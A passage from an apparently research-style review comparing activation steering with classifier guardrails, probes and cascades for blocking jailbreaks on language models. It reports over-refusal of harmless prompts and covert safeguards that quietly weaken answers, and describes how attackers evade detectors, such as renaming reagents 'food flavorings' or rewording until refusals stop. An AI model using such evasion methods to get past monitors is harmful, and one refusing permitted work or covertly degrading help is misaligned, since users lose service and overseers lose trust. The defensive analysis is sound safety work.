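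These tests used fixed wording, not text optimised to set off the gate. The adaptive tests by Bosco and Srinivasan and by Sheng and colleagues covered only attempts to obtain harmful answers. They don't show how much text an attacker would need to provoke a refusal, or how well that text would work across documents.

Making a gate harder to silence can also make it easier to trigger. For example, the weighted score would still be 7.4 if the 50 high-scoring tokens were a quotation in a news article that the user wanted summarised. Lowering the threshold catches more disguised attacks, but it can also catch more harmless prompts. These trade-offs follow from how the detector works, and Bosco and Srinivasan did not test them with deliberately provocative documents.

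The harm from a false trigger also depends on what the steering does. Steering toward refusal can leave the user with no answer, whereas activation capping should still let the model summarise a document.

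## Steering compared with classifiers that block or refuse

Every gate contains a detector, which can also be used without steering. When the detector fires, the system could stop the model and send the user a fixed refusal. This takes almost no computation and can't produce incoherent text, so steering is worth using only if it has a benefit that a refusal lacks.

### One detector, two responses

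Bosco and Srinivasan compared the two responses directly on Falcon-Mamba 7B. Both systems used the same probe and the same threshold. When the probe fired, one system pushed the model towards refusal throughout its answer and the other returned a canned message. The harmless prompts came from XSTest and from a harder benchmark, OR-Bench. All figures are percentages:

| Response | Attacks that succeeded | XSTest prompts refused | OR-Bench prompts refused |
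|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 | 2.0 | 32.5 |
| Fixed refusal | 0 | 2.0 | 47.5 |
| Steering | 0 | 2.0 | 46.3 |

The detector wrongly flagged 21% of the OR-Bench prompts. The system with the canned message refused all of those, and the steered model refused 94%. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 80 prompts, in which case the two systems differed by one refusal.

Steering was also harder to set up than a fixed refusal, which has no strength to tune. Only one of the tested strengths worked, since weaker steering didn't stop the attacks and stronger steering damaged the generated text.

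A fixed refusal has a clearer advantage against role-play attacks. On Falcon-Mamba, steering cut their success rate from 81.5% to 30%. Of 200 steered answers, 169 opened with a disclaimer, but some of those still gave the instructions. The success rate was also 30% when steering was always on, so missed detections don't explain the failures. A fixed refusal would have ended the answer wherever the detector fired. On Mistral 7B, steering towards refusal raised the attacks' success rate from 63.5% to 78%.

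This is roughly what one should expect, because if the goal is a refusal, steering the model towards one can at best work as well as sending one directly. The test used an on-off gate. A graded gate might let the model answer more of the harmless prompts that were wrongly flagged, because it would steer them less, but it would steer a harmful prompt with the same score just as weakly.

### How production guardrails work

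A classifier guardrail can read the text of a conversation, the model's activations, or both. Anthropic has published a detailed account of its system, Constitutional Classifiers. The first generation started from a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language about what the model may help with. Anthropic used the rules to generate training examples, then trained one classifier to read prompts and another to read answers. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computation by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

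Classifiers that read prompts and answers separately missed some attacks. For example, attackers told the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so the answer looked innocent by itself. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) fixed much of this weakness with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer alongside the prompt while the model is still writing. This was more robust but took 50% more compute.

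They then cut the cost with a cascade, in which a cheap detector screens everything and passes suspicious cases to a stronger one. In the final version, the cheap detector is a linear probe that reads every layer of the protected model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It smooths its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd token doesn't trigger it. About 5.5% of traffic goes on to a text classifier built from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. For those cases the system combines the two scores:

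z = 0.55 z(probe) + 0.45 z(text classifier)

Combining a probe with a text classifier helps because they make different mistakes. On a set of jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's scores than the scores of two text classifiers agreed with each other.

The next table compares the four versions. A serious failure is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

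| System | Added compute (oldest = 100) | Serious failures found | Production queries refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050 |

The saving in compute is large. Anthropic estimates that the final system's overhead is about 1% of the compute needed to run the larger Claude Opus 4.

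The gain in robustness is less certain. At the oldest system's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious failures on average, and chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. No participant in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions against either cascade. But expert testers outside the programme found such jailbreaks for the cascade of two text classifiers, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

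Anthropic reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from the 0.38% published for the original system to 0.05%. But compared with the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third. The two middle systems also refused fewer queries than the final one.

### What a probe can't settle alone

Google DeepMind uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks on its Gemini models. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compared several designs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to act as the classifier. Their chosen probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Its error rates, in per cent, were often close to Flash's and sometimes better:

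| Test | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding requests | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Missed short attacks | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Missed attacks using known jailbreaks | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Missed attacks hidden in a story | 42.5 | 20.7 |

The cascade uses two thresholds on the probe's score. It lets a prompt through if the score is below the lower threshold, flags it if the score is above the upper one, and sends anything in between to Flash. Passing about 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower overall error than either detector alone. The cascade could also beat Flash while costing about a fiftieth as much, though the error bars were wide.

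When attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than caught attacks. Given a million ordinary coding requests and 100 short attacks, the probe would catch 91 attacks and raise 7,000 false alarms at the rates in the table. To account for this, Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds using an error score that weights the false-alarm rate on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks.

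Most steering gates act on a probe's score alone, so the same arithmetic applies to them, but they have no second check. A second check can be computed from the activations, without running another language model. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) does this with a cascade that starts with an ordinary linear probe and stops there if the probability of harm is clearly high or low. Otherwise it adds terms that multiply entries of the activation together, which can detect combinations that a weighted sum misses. The cascade performed about as well as computing every term for every prompt, and used little more compute than the linear probe. A steering gate could use a similar cascade.

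### Speed, upkeep and access

Steering and blocking differ little in speed when both start from a probe. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. Steering also has to edit the activations, which takes little computation in the simpler designs. A refusal can save time because the model doesn't have to write an answer. The second stage of a cascade is slower, but most users never reach it.

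The two approaches differ more in upkeep. A text classifier doesn't depend on the protected model's activations, so it can stay in place when the developer replaces that model. A probe usually needs at least a new threshold, as Shire and Kim's tests showed. Probes can be moved between models, though. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) transferred safety monitors from Qwen-7B to Mistral-7B without labelled examples for the second model. Steering also needs the new model to respond to the intervention as the old one did.

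A separate classifier is also easier to change quickly. When Anthropic restored access to Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, it added a classifier aimed at one reported jailbreak technique. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the new classifier blocked that technique in over 99% of cases. A developer can replace a steering gate's probe just as quickly, but would still have to check that the steering works on the newly detected attacks.

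The approaches also require different access to the model. A company that uses someone else's model through an online service sees only text. It can add a text classifier, but it can't use probes, which read activations, or steering, which changes them, unless the provider offers that. Anyone running their own copy of an open model can use both, but can also leave the safeguards out.

### What a false trigger costs

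The cost of a false trigger depends mostly on what happens next:

| Response to a false alarm | What the user gets | Does the user know? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | no answer | yes |
| Visible switch to a weaker model | a complete but possibly worse answer | yes |
| Second classifier | usually the normal answer | usually nothing to know |
| Steering towards refusal | usually a refusal | usually |
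| Activation capping | an answer, perhaps in a changed tone | probably not |

When steering pushes towards refusal, a false trigger does nearly as much harm as it does with a canned message, as the 94% figure shows. Milder edits do less harm each time, but they may happen far more often. In Anthropic's final system, a million queries lead to about 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals. Suppose a gate used the same probe and threshold but steered all 55,000. Even if all 500 refusals were mistakes, steering would do less total harm only if it reduced the value of each answer by less than about 1% on average. A gentle correction of tone might stay within that limit, but a push towards refusal could not. A designer with no second stage would probably set a stricter threshold, which would reduce false triggers but miss more attacks.

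Mistaken blocks matter commercially even when the user still gets an answer. Claude Fable 5 passes flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. Yet *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms. Anthropic still blocked work such as virology and toxicology, which can serve both medicine and weapons.

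### Problems that a refusal doesn't solve

The case for steering is strongest when the user should get a different answer from the one the model would have given, rather than no answer. Persona drift is the best example. If a model has begun to encourage a delusion in a lonely or distressed user, a canned refusal ends the conversation at a bad moment. In the cases that Lu and colleagues replayed, capping kept the conversation going.

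Similarly, if one sentence of a long summary is mildly insulting, blocking the summary throws away everything else. Steering gated token by token can soften that sentence and leave the rest nearly unchanged. Blocking partway through an answer also leaves the user with a fragment, whereas steering can redirect the answer as the model writes it.

Factual error is a weaker example. A model that refused every question it might get wrong would be useless, so correcting its errors would be very valuable. But there is little evidence that steering can do this, given MERA's weak results on exam questions and the correct answers lost under Dr. No.

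A graded gate can also apply a partial correction when the detector is unsure. This suits properties that vary by degree, such as tone, where half a correction to a slightly rude sentence may be right. It suits a request for bomb-making instructions less well, because the person asking is either dangerous or not. At a detector score of 0.5, half-strength steering gives an innocent chemistry student a worse answer and may still give an attacker a usable one. A classifier cascade instead uses more computation to find out which of them is asking, which seems the better response to this kind of doubt.

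Instead of refusing or steering when a detector fires, the system could discard the draft and ask the model to try again with a reminder, or pass the conversation to another model. Plain instructions can be hard to beat, and they did better than gates in the test by Gurgurov and colleagues that covered only style. The case for capping would therefore be stronger if capping did better than a reminder sent whenever the projection falls below the same floor. It might, since a model that has drifted far into a character may not follow the reminder, and a second draft takes time.

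### Edits that nobody sees

When a classifier refuses a request, the user knows and can complain or rephrase, and the developer can count refusals and review a sample. When steering partially edits the model's activations, the answer still looks ordinary, so a user who gets a worse answer may blame the model or themselves instead of the steering.

Anthropic faced this objection in June 2026. The first system card for Claude Fable 5 described safeguards against requests for help with building frontier language models, such as designing the infrastructure to train them. The developer and blogger Willison (2026) recorded that the safeguards would limit the model's effectiveness through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors or fine-tuning a small number of parameters, and would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers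 called this "secret sabotage", and the company reversed the policy a day after the release, according to Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic replaced the safeguards with a switch to an Opus model, according to the changelog in its *System Card* (2026).

These safeguards were meant to make answers worse, whereas capping and detoxification are meant to make them better. Much of the anger was about that aim and Anthropic's power over its competitors. But the edit is hard to notice in both cases, and a false trigger would have given an innocent engineer deliberately weakened help with no sign that anything was wrong.

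Anthropic's argument for keeping safeguards invisible has merit. "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust," the company said in a statement quoted in The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026). Attackers who get a refusal know they have hit the detector, and they can keep rewording the request until the refusals stop. Anthropic said that invisible safeguards could be narrower, with very few false positives, and that making them visible would mean more false positives for a while. Invisible safeguards may therefore spare some harmless users a mistaken block, but the harmless users they do affect have no way to find out.

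Developers can audit steering if they log the gate's reading and the size of the push at every token, much as they would log a classifier's score. This log would not show how the push changed the answer. To find that out, they would have to regenerate a sample of answers without steering and compare the two versions. They could also tell the user that the system had adjusted an answer, though that would give up the secrecy that Anthropic described.

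Automated review can also miss partial failures. Some steered role-play answers opened with a disclaimer and then complied, and a search for refusal wording would count them as refusals.

### Using both

No published study seems to have tested a system that refuses the clear cases and steers the doubtful ones. Bosco and Srinivasan used either refusal or steering. Cunningham and colleagues suggest, as future work, feeding classifier signals directly into the model's text generation. Fable 5's first safeguards would have put steering behind a detector in a commercial product, but they were withdrawn too quickly to provide much evidence of how well that works.

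Combining blocking with steering would gain little if both relied on the same probe, because an attack that kept the probe from detecting harm would disable both. Anthropic's cascade benefits from detectors that make different mistakes, but steering adds no new information about whether a request is harmful. A more promising design would use a text classifier and a probe together to decide whether to block dangerous requests, and use capping, based on a separate measurement, to keep the model in character in the remaining conversations. To test it, researchers could handle the same flagged conversations with a fixed refusal, a visible switch to another model, and steering. They could then count the harmful answers under each method and have raters score the answers to harmless users without knowing which method produced them.
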